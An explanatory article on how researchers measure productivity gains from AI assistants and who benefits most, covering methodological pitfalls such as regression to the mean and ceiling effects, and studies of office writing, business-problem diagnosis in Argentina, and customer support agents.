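# Measuring capability gains from AI assistance and who benefits most

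## How gains from AI assistance are measured

People now use large language models, which produce text and computer code on request, to draft reports, answer customers, write software and prepare legal documents. Their work usually improves, but some people gain more than others, which matters for pay, hiring and training. An assistant narrows the performance gap between colleagues if it helps weaker performers most, and widens it if it helps stronger performers most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) tabulates ten studies of who gains more, in jobs from taxi driving to investment analysis. Weaker workers gained more in seven of the studies, and stronger workers in three. Such results need to be compared with care because the same data can show a gap shrinking or growing, depending on how researchers measure it. Whether people can do anything better once the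 assistant is gone is a separate question.

### The gain for one person and for a group

If a worker finishes six tasks in an hour with AI available, six is her assisted performance. Her gain from assistance is six minus the number she would have finished in the same hour without AI. Nobody can observe that second number, because she spent the hour with AI. Having her work another hour without it does not reveal the number either, because by then she has had practice, is tired, or faces different tasks.

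Researchers can't observe how the same person would have scored on a task both with and without AI, so they estimate the average gain across a group. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI. With enough people, the two groups are similar in skill, mood and motivation, so the average score of the group without AI (the control group) approximates what the AI group would have scored without it. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the average gain.

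To find out who benefits, researchers also need to measure each person's baseline ability at the task, without AI, before anyone has access to it. They split people into a weaker and a stronger half by baseline ability, then compare those with AI to those without it within each half. AI narrows the gap between the halves if the weaker half gains more and widens it if the weaker half gains less. Sorting people by their scores during the experiment would not work, because the AI may already have moved some of them from one half to the other.

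Comparing the gains of two halves of a sample is less precise than measuring the overall gain, because each half's gain is estimated from half the people and the difference combines the errors in both estimates. With groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference is twice the margin on the overall gain, so researchers need about four times as many people to measure the difference equally well. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that AI helps on average but too small to show who benefits most.

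The measured effect of AI assistance can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore objects to the popular word "uplift", which treats improvement as the expected result. It recommends instead that researchers state which AI system each trial tests, on which outcome, for which people and compared with what.

### Points, per cent and the top of the scale

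Take two workers whose scores with and without AI are, for the sake of argument, both known.

| Worker | Tasks per hour without AI | Tasks per hour with AI | Gain in tasks | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 6 | 2 | 50 |
| Strong | 8 | 11 | 3 | 37.5 |

AI has widened the gap between the strong and the weak worker from four tasks to five, but it has narrowed the gap in relative terms, since the strong worker used to finish twice as much as the weak one and now finishes 1.83 times as much. Both measures are correct, and they suit different purposes. An employer who earns a fixed sum per task will care about the difference in tasks, while someone who wants to know whether the weak worker is catching up in relative terms will care about the ratio. According to Benzell and Myers, one of the most common choices is the difference in output, whereas standard measures of inequality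 such as the Gini coefficient divide by the overall level.

If both workers take a test with only ten tasks, the strong worker completes all ten with AI and records a gain of two, the same as the weak worker's. The measured gap is then four with or without AI, even though AI actually widened it. This distortion, called a ceiling effect, arises when the best performers are so near the top score that the test cannot record their full gains. On a nine-task test, the same AI would even appear to narrow the gap. Using harder tasks or an outcome with no upper limit reduces the problem.

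Success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a group that starts with a higher rate has less room to improve. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, compared people with less and more education on a written task in which they had to find the root cause of a problem. Without AI, 49.5 per cent of the less educated group found it, against 64.7 per cent of the more educated group. With AI, 84.1 and 88.1 per cent did. Cruces and colleagues report that the less educated group gained 11.2 percentage points more, but the more educated group had only 35.3 points left to gain. AI reduced the failure rate by similar proportions in both groups, 69 per cent among the less educated and 66 per cent among the more educated.

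### Standard deviations as a common unit

Studies score performance on different scales, such as essay grades from 1 to 7 or counts of finished tasks, so their raw results cannot be compared directly. Researchers usually divide each gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 10 points on a test with an SD of 20 is therefore 0.5 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.5 SD would lift an average person above roughly 69 per cent of those working without AI.

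The size of a gain measured in standard deviations (SDs) depends on who took part in the study. A 10-point gain is a full SD among closely matched professionals whose scores have an SD of 10, but the same gain is a smaller fraction of an SD in a more varied group. For the same reason, researchers who compare weak and strong performers should divide both gains by one shared SD, because dividing each gain by its own group's SD can reverse which group appears to benefit more. Measuring different outcomes in SDs also doesn't make them interchangeable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) caution that half an SD of speed and half an SD of creative quality are not worth the same to someone making a practical decision.

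### Regression to the mean

A test score reflects both skill and luck, such as a good night's sleep, a familiar topic or a lenient grader. People who score at the bottom have usually had some bad luck on top of low skill, and the bad luck tends not to repeat. On the next test they score closer to the average, and the people at the top drop back. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens with or without treatment.

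The reliability of a test, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, determines how far scores move on a retest. At a reliability of 0.6, a group picked for its extreme scores keeps on average 60 per cent of its distance from the mean. Trochim's *Regression to the Mean* gives the general rule that the group moves 100(1 − r) per cent of the way back to the mean, where r is the correlation between the two tests. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) gives an example with a reliability of 0.61, in which a patient who scores 70 on a scale with a mean of 50 can expect to score 62.2 the next time without any treatment.

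Apply this to AI. The mean is 50, the reliability is 0.6, practice changes nothing, and the AI adds exactly 10 points for everybody.

| Group by first score | First test | Second test without AI | Second test with AI | Change from first test, with AI | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 38 | 48 | +18 | +10 |
| Strong | 70 | 62 | 72 | +2 | +10 |

A researcher who compared only scores before and after would wrongly conclude that weak performers gained nine times as much as strong ones. In the control group, weak performers rise by 8 points and strong performers fall by 8. Subtracting the control group's second scores from those of the AI group therefore gives the true gain of 10 points for both weak and strong performers.

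Random assignment does not make the baseline test more reliable, however. With so much luck in the first score, some people in both the weak and strong groups belong nearer the middle. If the gain rises or falls steadily with skill, comparing the two groups at a reliability of 0.6 detects only about 60 per cent of the true difference in gains, so any narrowing or widening of the skill gap looks smaller than it is.

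Regression to the mean affected the results of *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 children aged 7 to 12. Each child made up one story with an AI system that suggested keywords and drew pictures, and another with a paper storyboard. Experts rated the stories from 1 to 5. The third of children with the weakest storyboard stories gained 0.81 points with AI, the strongest third lost 0.29, and the gap between the lower and upper halves shrank by 83.5 per cent. But the researchers used the storyboard score both to sort the children and as the baseline for measuring their gains, so a child who had an off day with the storyboard landed in the bottom third and also showed an inflated gain.

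Fan and colleagues used some raters to sort the children and the others to calculate the gains. The pattern held, so lenient or harsh rating cannot fully explain it. A child's off day still could, because all the raters judged the same storyboard story. The team concedes that it could not fully exclude regression to the mean without an independent first test. It had stronger evidence against a ceiling effect, since the strongest third averaged about 3.8 out of 5 and had room to improve.

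### Being offered AI and using it

Experimenters can give people an AI tool but can rarely make them use it, and some members of a control group will use a chatbot on their own. The safe comparison is therefore between everyone who was randomly offered the tool and everyone who was not, which measures the effect of the offer. Comparing people who used AI with those who did not would lose the benefit of random assignment, because keener or more skilled people may be more likely to use it.

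Researchers can then work out the effect of using AI if they assume that the offer changes scores only by getting people to use it. If the offer raises the average score by 3 points and the share of users by 60 percentage points, then use adds 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points for the people whom the offer persuaded to use AI.

Who benefits most can depend on whether a study measures the effect of offering people an AI tool or the effect of using it. If using the tool adds 10 points to anyone's score, but 90 per cent of strong performers and only 30 per cent of weak ones use it when offered, the offer raises average scores by 9 points among the strong and 3 among the weak. The offer widens the gap even though the tool is equally useful to both groups. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool should look at the effect of the offer, because it includes the people who don't use the tool.

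*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters and used text similarity to measure how closely applicants tailored their letters. It measured each applicant's earlier skill from letters written before the tool existed. For each standard deviation of earlier skill, the effect of having access to the tool fell by 54 per cent of the average effect. This linear estimate implies that an applicant two standard deviations above the mean gained nothing. The tool narrowed the gap between more and less skilled writers, but the effect of access alone cannot show whether skilled writers didn't use the tool or used it and gained little.

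### Human alone, AI alone and both together

Most experiments compare people working with AI to people working without it. This shows whether AI helps people. To find out whether the person adds anything to the AI, researchers also need the AI's own score on the same tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from one experiment that used the same set-up for each task.

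| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for cases where a person working with AI does better than the person alone. They use "synergy" for cases where the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, a gain that comes from the joint process. On hotel reviews, people improved by 14 points with AI but would have improved by 18 if they had copied its answers. On birds, the pair did better than either alone, so people must have accepted the AI's advice in many cases where it was right and overruled it in some where it was wrong.

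Showing that people do better with AI than without it is a weaker result than showing that they also beat the AI alone, because when the AI is better than the person, the person can improve just by copying its output. Copying also narrows the gaps between workers. Suppose one worker finishes 4 tasks alone and another finishes 8. If both hand in the output of an AI that finishes 9, the weaker worker gains 5 and the stronger gains 1. The gap between them disappears, though neither has shown any skill at working with AI.

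Comparing people who use AI with people working alone is still useful, for instance where the law or a safety rule requires a person to decide. But it is often the only comparison researchers can make. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered in 2026 included a score for the AI alone. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) likewise point out that in chess research, better human play with a machine does not establish synergy.

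Experimenters sometimes find that a person and an AI working together outperform the better of the two alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of human and model alone, an improvement of about 10 per cent. Even when working alone, both the people and the model had the output of a conventional optimisation algorithm to work from.

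### What people produce with AI and what they can do afterwards

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology occur while a person is using it, and effects of it are what the person retains when later working without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* compares the first to playing the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, and the second to having become a more rhythmical player.

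Experiments on AI can measure both the gain in assisted performance and carry-over, which is the difference that earlier AI use makes to later unassisted performance (the score of work a person produces with no AI available). Carry-over can be positive if people learn from the AI, or negative if using it makes them miss practice. The two results can differ within one study. Cruces and colleagues found that AI narrowed the gap between education groups, but the gap was still there in a follow-up exercise without AI.

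Carry-over is measured by comparing people's unaided scores after using AI with those of similar people who practised without it, but people often use the wrong comparison. Suppose a student scores 50 before using AI, 70 with it and 50 after losing it. The 20-point drop shows that the tool was useful, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a drop is not evidence of damage to the person. The equal scores before and after don't show that AI had no effect, either. If similar students who practised without AI now score 55, the carry-over is −5. If they have grown rusty and score 47, it is +3.

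Assisted performance and carry-over require different experiments. To measure assisted performance, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. To measure carry-over, they randomly assign people to practice with or without AI, then give both groups the same new tasks without it. Ideally, they test both groups again some weeks later, since the effect may fade or grow. To learn whether carry-over is larger for weak performers than for strong ones, they also need to test everyone before the practice period.

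*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used this three-part sequence with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with AI help available at a randomly set price, then without AI again, while another group never had AI. The rate at which participants earned rewards rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. The cheap-help group improved by 0.63 less than the group without AI, although its before-and-after results alone would suggest that AI had helped it learn. The evidence for this shortfall is weak because it passed only a lenient one-sided test at the 10 per cent level.

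Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues require researchers who claim that AI use had no carry-over effect to name a margin too small to matter and then show that the effect falls within it. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small study will miss most differences.

Carry-over can also distort measurements of assisted performance. In a crossover design, each person works once with AI and once without, in random order, which requires fewer participants and cancels out differences between them. This works only if the first session does not affect the second. In medicine, researchers leave a gap between treatments so that a drug can wear off, but *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* explains that the design may not be feasible for trials of pain treatments with lasting effects. Someone who learns from an AI how to structure a report better will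 keep using that method in a later session without AI, so the gain from assistance will look too small.

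## Professional writing and business problems

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first well-known experiment on office writing with a chatbot in January and February 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster, graders rated their work 18 per cent higher, and the weaker writers gained most in quality. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have far surpassed, so the size of these gains is mainly of historical interest. The experiment also raised the still unresolved question of how to interpret a person's grade when a machine wrote most of the text.

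### The design and the main results

The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. They wrote press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails in two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. The first task measured baseline ability. Before the second, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, received some guidance and were told they could use it if they wished. The other half, the control group, signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Four fifths of the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT, but so did 10 to 20 per cent of the control group, so the results understate the effect of using it.

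Everyone received $10 and could earn up to $14 more for quality. Most participants earned $1 for each grade point, and some of these could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 out of 7. ChatGPT saved about as much time with the $3 bonus as without it, so people weren't simply hurrying because good work paid too little. A fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. ChatGPT raised their grades by 0.33 SD, but this group was too small to rule out an effect of zero.

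Three experienced professionals from the same occupation graded each piece without knowing who had used ChatGPT. They earned a bonus for agreeing with one another, yet the correlation between two graders' scores for the same piece was only 0.44. On the second task, the average grade was 3.80 in the control group and 4.53 in the ChatGPT group.

To find out who gained most, Noy and Zhang compared each person's grades from the same grader on two tasks. In the control group, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored on average only 0.41 points higher on the second, as expected from regression to the mean. In the ChatGPT group, the difference on the second task was 0.14 points, so offering people ChatGPT removed about two thirds of the lead that would otherwise have remained.

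The gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed in quality but not in speed. People with low first grades gained one to two points, people with high first grades kept their grades, and both groups saved about ten minutes. An employer who only counted finished pieces would miss the weaker writers' improvement in quality.

### Grading text that the machine wrote

In the ChatGPT group, 33 per cent of participants said they submitted the chatbot's first answer unedited, and another 53 per cent said they edited before submitting. Most of this editing was slight, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. Those who edited were active for 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of them for two minutes or less. An earlier draft with 444 participants, which Noy and Zhang circulated in March 2023, put the unedited share at 68 per cent, a figure still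 cited in discussions of the experiment.

The draft also tested whether people were adding anything to ChatGPT's output. If they were, they should have spent substantial time editing or prompting, or their essays should have earned higher grades than ChatGPT's raw output. Noy and Zhang found neither. People who spent longer on the text after pasting it in got no better grades, and the average ChatGPT user scored no higher than raw ChatGPT text assessed by the same kind of grader. People gained from assistance but showed no sign of synergy, in the sense used above.

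A rough calculation shows that copying alone could produce about as much narrowing as was measured, even if the weaker writers learned nothing and the stronger ones contributed nothing. The calculation assumes that the four fifths who used ChatGPT all handed in text whose quality was unrelated to their skill, and that stronger writers in the other fifth kept the control group's lead of 0.41 points. Strong and weak writers were about equally likely to use the tool, so the lead across the whole group would be a fifth of 0.41, or about 0.08. The measured lead of 0.14 is well within the margin of error of that figure.

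Another result in the draft supports the same conclusion. People whose writing was poor relative to their other skills did not gain unusually much. If ChatGPT had mainly helped by turning good ideas into good prose, these people should have gained more than others.

Someone who needs a press release benefits from the improvement whoever wrote it, but the grade is now much less useful for identifying which employees write well, because it mostly measures ChatGPT's writing. The tasks made this more likely because they called for generic prose that a participant could request with a short prompt. They also didn't require accurate facts, so careful writers had little chance to earn credit for catching errors. Noy and Zhang expected human skill to matter more in real jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, they asked participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work why not. About a third said it wasn't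 useful to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their particular customers or products.

Teachers face the same difficulty. *Product vs. Process* (2025) used screen recordings to study how learners of English edited AI text in their compositions. Most kinds of editing had little relation to the grades human raters gave, but compositions with more AI-written words tended to score higher. This correlation suggests that raters were largely rewarding the AI text, though students who used more of it may have differed in other ways.

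Forster, Kee and Li (2025), in *From Digital Divide to Equity-Enhancing Diffusion*, had 170 students each write one essay with AI and one without, and scored the essays with computer-aided text analysis. All students did better with AI, and the less skilful writers gained more. The team found no evidence that skilful writers used AI in more sophisticated or beneficial ways. The result agrees with Noy and Zhang's but is limited evidence by itself. With only two essays per student, regression to the mean may have exaggerated the weaker writers' gains, as in the study of children's stories. Software that scores the finished text also can't separate the student's contribution from the AI's.

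### A business problem and an education gap

People in the same occupation have usually had similar schooling and passed through similar hiring, so experiments within one occupation miss much of the difference in skill across all workers. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, outside any firm, between September and November 2025. The less educated group had 520 people who had finished secondary school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The other 654 people had completed more than half of a degree.

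Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store, with a report that contained text, a chart and a table. Their reply had to answer three questions about the cause and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report, and 84 per cent of them used it. The best performers earned supermarket vouchers worth about $18, more than fifteen hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage. The team ranked people only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI.

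Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, graded every reply ten times against a fixed list of criteria, with two thirds of the weight on content and one third on writing. Two economics students who didn't know who had used AI graded a tenth of the replies by hand, and their grades correlated with the model's at above 0.9. The model could still have scored AI-written prose slightly higher than it deserved, but this would have raised the scores of both education groups and largely cancelled out of the difference between their gains.

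The table gives the average scores in SDs of the less educated group without AI, whose own average is set to zero.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap between them | 0.548 | 0.139 | −0.408 |

AI narrowed the gap in scores between more and less educated people from 0.548 SD to 0.139 SD, closing about three quarters of it. Less educated people with AI also scored far above more educated people without it.

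The best estimate is that the gap narrowed by three quarters, but given the standard errors, the true narrowing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.65 SD. The remaining gap of 0.139 SD is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.110), although more educated people were slightly ahead on both writing and content. A ceiling effect probably explains little of the narrowing, since only 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the more educated reached the top band of scores with AI.

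The gap narrowed by almost the same amount for content (0.389 SD) and writing (0.382 SD), so the assistant could supply the diagnosis as well as tidy up people's prose. In the children's storytelling study, where the tool offered only keywords and pictures, Fan and colleagues found that the gap shrank mainly in creativity and richness, and less in coherence and narrative structure.

In Argentina too, many of those who used the assistant pasted its text in full: 64 per cent overall, 70 per cent of less educated users and 60 per cent of more educated ones. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's parts. More educated users gave somewhat more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, and 22 per cent of them deliberately spread the work over several messages, compared with 14 per cent of less educated users. Cruces and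 colleagues think these habits help explain why some of the gap remained. Forster and colleagues found no such advantage among skilful student writers, but their students probably differed less in education than the Argentine adults.

An earlier British experiment seems to contradict the Argentine result. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, encouraged about half of 1,041 working-age adults to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Participants improved a badly written email, assessed two opposing texts on a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. ChatGPT raised average grades on all three tasks, by 0.41 to 0.92 SD. It narrowed differences within occupations in most cases, but not differences between education groups, and it widened the gap between younger and older workers. Cruces and colleagues point out that in the British study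 people with more and less education did equally well without AI, so there was no education gap to close. The Argentine team had designed and piloted a task that less educated people would find harder, so its result applies to work on which education already makes a difference.

### The follow-up without AI

Cruces and colleagues tested participants after taking the assistant away, whereas Noy and Zhang did not set a third task to see how people wrote after losing ChatGPT. Right after sending their replies, participants answered three more questions for money, without AI. In one, worth half of the follow-up score, they had to explain the root cause to the boss, who had not yet read the email. The other two were multiple-choice questions about the material.

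| Group | Follow-up score, never had AI | Follow-up score, had AI earlier | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 0.171 | +0.171 |
| More educated | 0.300 | 0.371 | +0.071 |
| Gap between them | 0.300 | 0.200 | −0.100 |

The less educated group kept a small part of its gain, with a statistically significant carry-over of 0.171 SD, while the more educated group's 0.071 SD was not significant. Neither group did worse on average for having used AI, though the margin of error for the more educated group includes a loss of up to about 0.09 SD. The education gap persisted. It was 0.100 SD smaller among people who had used AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.398).

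All of the carry-over came from the question about the root cause. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had used AI scored slightly lower than the control group in both education groups, but the differences were less than 0.08 SD and could be due to chance. Many participants had just read the assistant's diagnosis of the root cause, and anyone who remembered it could repeat it to the boss without having become better at diagnosing business problems. Cruces and colleagues accept this limit. They avoid the word "learning" because participants did not have to apply the same skills to a new problem and because the questions came immediately after the task. The follow-up therefore measures short-run performance rather than durable skill.

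The team also split the people who had been offered AI by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who requested a lot of help, quick and slow workers submitted similarly good replies, scoring 1.97 and 1.88 SD. When they then worked without the assistant, the quick workers scored 0.07 SD and the slow workers 0.73 SD. An employer who saw only the assisted replies could not have told who understood the problem. But participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may have been more diligent or more interested to begin with. The differences remained after the team adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these measures diligence.

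## Customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed people in their real jobs for months, whereas the experiments on writing and business problems were short and used invented tasks. The 5,172 agents in the study answered technical questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and the newest and weakest agents gained most. The paper proposes that AI passes the best workers' practices on to everyone else, and it also examines how agents coped when the assistant broke down. It was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but people still quote the slightly different figures from a version circulated in April 2023, which were 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices.

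### The tool and the rollout

Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. About 89 per cent of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Turnover was so high that the company considered anyone with more than six months in the job very experienced.

During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent could see the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. The developers built the tool on GPT-3, an early large language model, and trained it further on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of top-performing agents. The tool offered nothing on topics with too few past chats.

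The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, but only two people ran the sessions and the budget covered a limited number of agents. Members of the same team therefore got the tool at different times, and most of the 5,172 agents never got it.

Managers tended to give the tool to stronger agents first. Agents who eventually got it were resolving 2.0 issues per hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Comparing users with non-users would therefore count this existing lead as an effect of the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one agent gets the tool in November and goes from 2.0 issues per hour in October to 2.5 in December. A colleague who doesn't get it until January goes from 1.8 to 2.0 over the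 same months. The colleague's improvement of 0.2 estimates how much the first agent would have improved without the tool, through practice or an easier season, so the estimated effect of the tool is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A regression makes this comparison for all agents at once and adjusts for each agent's usual productivity, the calendar month and time in the job.

The method works only if early adopters would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the others. Managers could have picked strong agents first without biasing the estimate, but picking agents who were about to improve would exaggerate the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's start date with the date anyone on the agent's team first got the tool, which depends less on the manager's opinion of that agent. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues per hour. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers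 with AI in Online Chats*, studied another support tool that a company introduced in stages, and tested whether agents' characteristics predicted when they got access.

A standard regression has another weakness when a tool is introduced in stages, because it partly compares agents who get the tool later with agents who already have it. If the earlier group is still improving because of the tool, the regression underestimates the effect. Four newer methods that avoid this problem gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58 issues per hour, or roughly 11 to 29 per cent. The tool clearly helped, but 15 per cent is only a rough estimate of how much.

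The company had also run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, but the researchers couldn't find out which agents were in its control group. They compared the 22 agents who received the tool with all agents who didn't yet have it, and found a gain of 0.20 issues per hour.

### Who gained

Agents resolved more issues mainly because they worked faster and handled more chats at once. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of issues resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

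Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured baseline ability by ranking agents on speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction over three months. The table shows the gain in issues resolved per hour by skill and by how long agents had been in the job when they got the tool.

| Skill before AI | Gain | Time in the job before AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
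| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Top fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced agents, and 36 per cent for the lowest fifth by skill. The top fifth gained almost nothing, so the gap in issues per hour narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. The best agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of them and their customers were a little less satisfied. The suggestions may have distracted these agents, or the agents may have sent adequate suggested replies when they could have written better ones.

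New agents also reached a given level of output sooner with the tool. All groups started at about 1.8 issues resolved per hour. Agents who had the tool from the beginning reached 2.5 after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. On several measures, agents with the tool and two months of experience did at least as well as agents without it who had more than six months. These comparisons are between different people, whom managers had not chosen at random. The newer agents were also using the tool when they were measured, so the results don't show that they knew as much as the more experienced agents.

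Regression to the mean could explain part of the narrowing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the weakest, middle and strongest thirds all resolved more issues after getting the tool, whereas regression alone would have pulled the strongest third down. Regression therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still have inflated the gains of weak agents and hidden some of the gains of strong ones. The estimates in the table don't correct for this, because they compare each group with its own past, adjusted for trends among agents in general, rather than with equally skilled agents who lacked the tool.

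*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which in early 2024 gave a suggestion tool to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Customer ratings rose slightly on average, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Access to the tool raised the ratings of the lowest fifth of agents by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale. For the top fifth, it lowered ratings by an estimated 0.28 points and raised the rate of repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool led top agents to switch between customers more. Top agents who used it spent about 27 per cent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, though the evidence for this increase is weak.

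The Alibaba trial supports the finding that weaker agents gain more, but its estimates by skill look too large. Among the lowest-rated fifth of agents, ratings of those with the tool rose by 0.80 points during the trial. If the tool raised them by 0.81 points, equally weak agents without it did not improve at all, although regression to the mean should have raised their ratings somewhat. Regression that the analysis did not remove may therefore explain some of the narrowing gap between weak and strong agents, and some of the loss among the strongest.

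### Does AI spread the practices of the best workers?

Good agents have habits they would struggle to write down as rules, such as judging when to ask one more question before offering a solution. A model trained on their chats can pick up these habits and suggest them to newcomers. The best agents would gain little, because the suggestions mostly describe what they already do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at how closely agents followed the suggestions, how their language changed and which problems they solved faster.

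Agents followed 38 per cent of suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month resolved 0.43 more issues per hour, and the fifth who followed the fewest resolved 0.21 more. Useful suggestions could explain this difference, but agents chose how many to follow, so those who followed more may have differed in other ways or had the most to gain. Both top and weaker agents followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of the top agents' chats fell slightly.

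The researchers then used software to rate how similar the agents' messages were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarity between the strongest and weakest fifths of agents was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. Weak agents changed their wording more than strong ones did, which suggests that weak agents came to write more like strong ones. This convergence shows that the tool spread certain phrases and approaches, but it doesn't show that agents learned them, because two agents who send the same suggested sentence will sound alike even if neither has learned anything from it.

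The pattern across topics is the best evidence that the tool supplied missing knowledge. Chats became 10.7 per cent shorter on the most common topics, payroll and account access, 13.6 per cent shorter on moderately rare topics, and 11.8 per cent shorter on the rarest, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reason that the tool helps less with common problems because agents already know how to handle them, and less with the rarest because it has too few examples to learn from. The pattern was clearer when they compared topics by how often each agent had met them, allowing for how common the topic was overall. The tool shortened chats by 14.2 per cent on the topics an agent had met least and by 10.0 per cent on the most familiar ones.

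None of this shows that the knowledge had to come from the best agents. The tool also linked to technical documents, which would likewise help most with unfamiliar problems. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ordinary ChatGPT narrowed the gap between writers even though it had not been trained on the best participants' work. Isolating the top agents' contribution would require comparing the tool with a version trained on average agents' chats or on the documents alone, a comparison Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not have.

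### When the tool stopped working

An agent can work faster with suggestions on the screen without learning anything. In *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI*, Eastwood reports that Danielle Li, one of the researchers, compared this to drivers using a navigation app to arrive sooner without thinking about the larger problem. Software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, let the researchers see how agents worked without the tool. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take.

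Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during outages of the tool with that of the same agents' chats before they had it. They could not examine quality because the company recorded the share of issues resolved only as a monthly figure. When the tool was working, chats were three to five minutes shorter than before adoption in each of the first twelve weeks. During outages in the first five weeks, the results were too noisy to show a reliable change. From the sixth to the eleventh week, chats during outages were 2.8 to 8.7 minutes shorter than before adoption. This delay of more than a month is consistent with agents learning gradually.

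The improvement was concentrated among the third of agents who had followed suggestions most in their first month. The third who had followed them least showed no consistent improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. But they did not split the outage results by skill, so we cannot tell from them whether weak agents retained more than strong ones.

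Several details in the figures weaken the case for learning:

- Chats were already getting shorter before agents got the tool, by about two minutes over the ten preceding weeks and by more than three minutes among those who later followed most suggestions. Some of the later improvement may continue this trend.
- In some weeks agents were faster without the tool than with it. In the seventh week, chats were 8.5 minutes shorter than before adoption during outages and 4.4 minutes shorter at other times. Learning alone can't easily explain this, so the chats during outages may have been easier.
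- For the agents who followed fewest suggestions, two of the early weeks have no estimate at all, and in two later weeks their chats were eight to nine minutes shorter. The contrast with keen followers is therefore uncertain.
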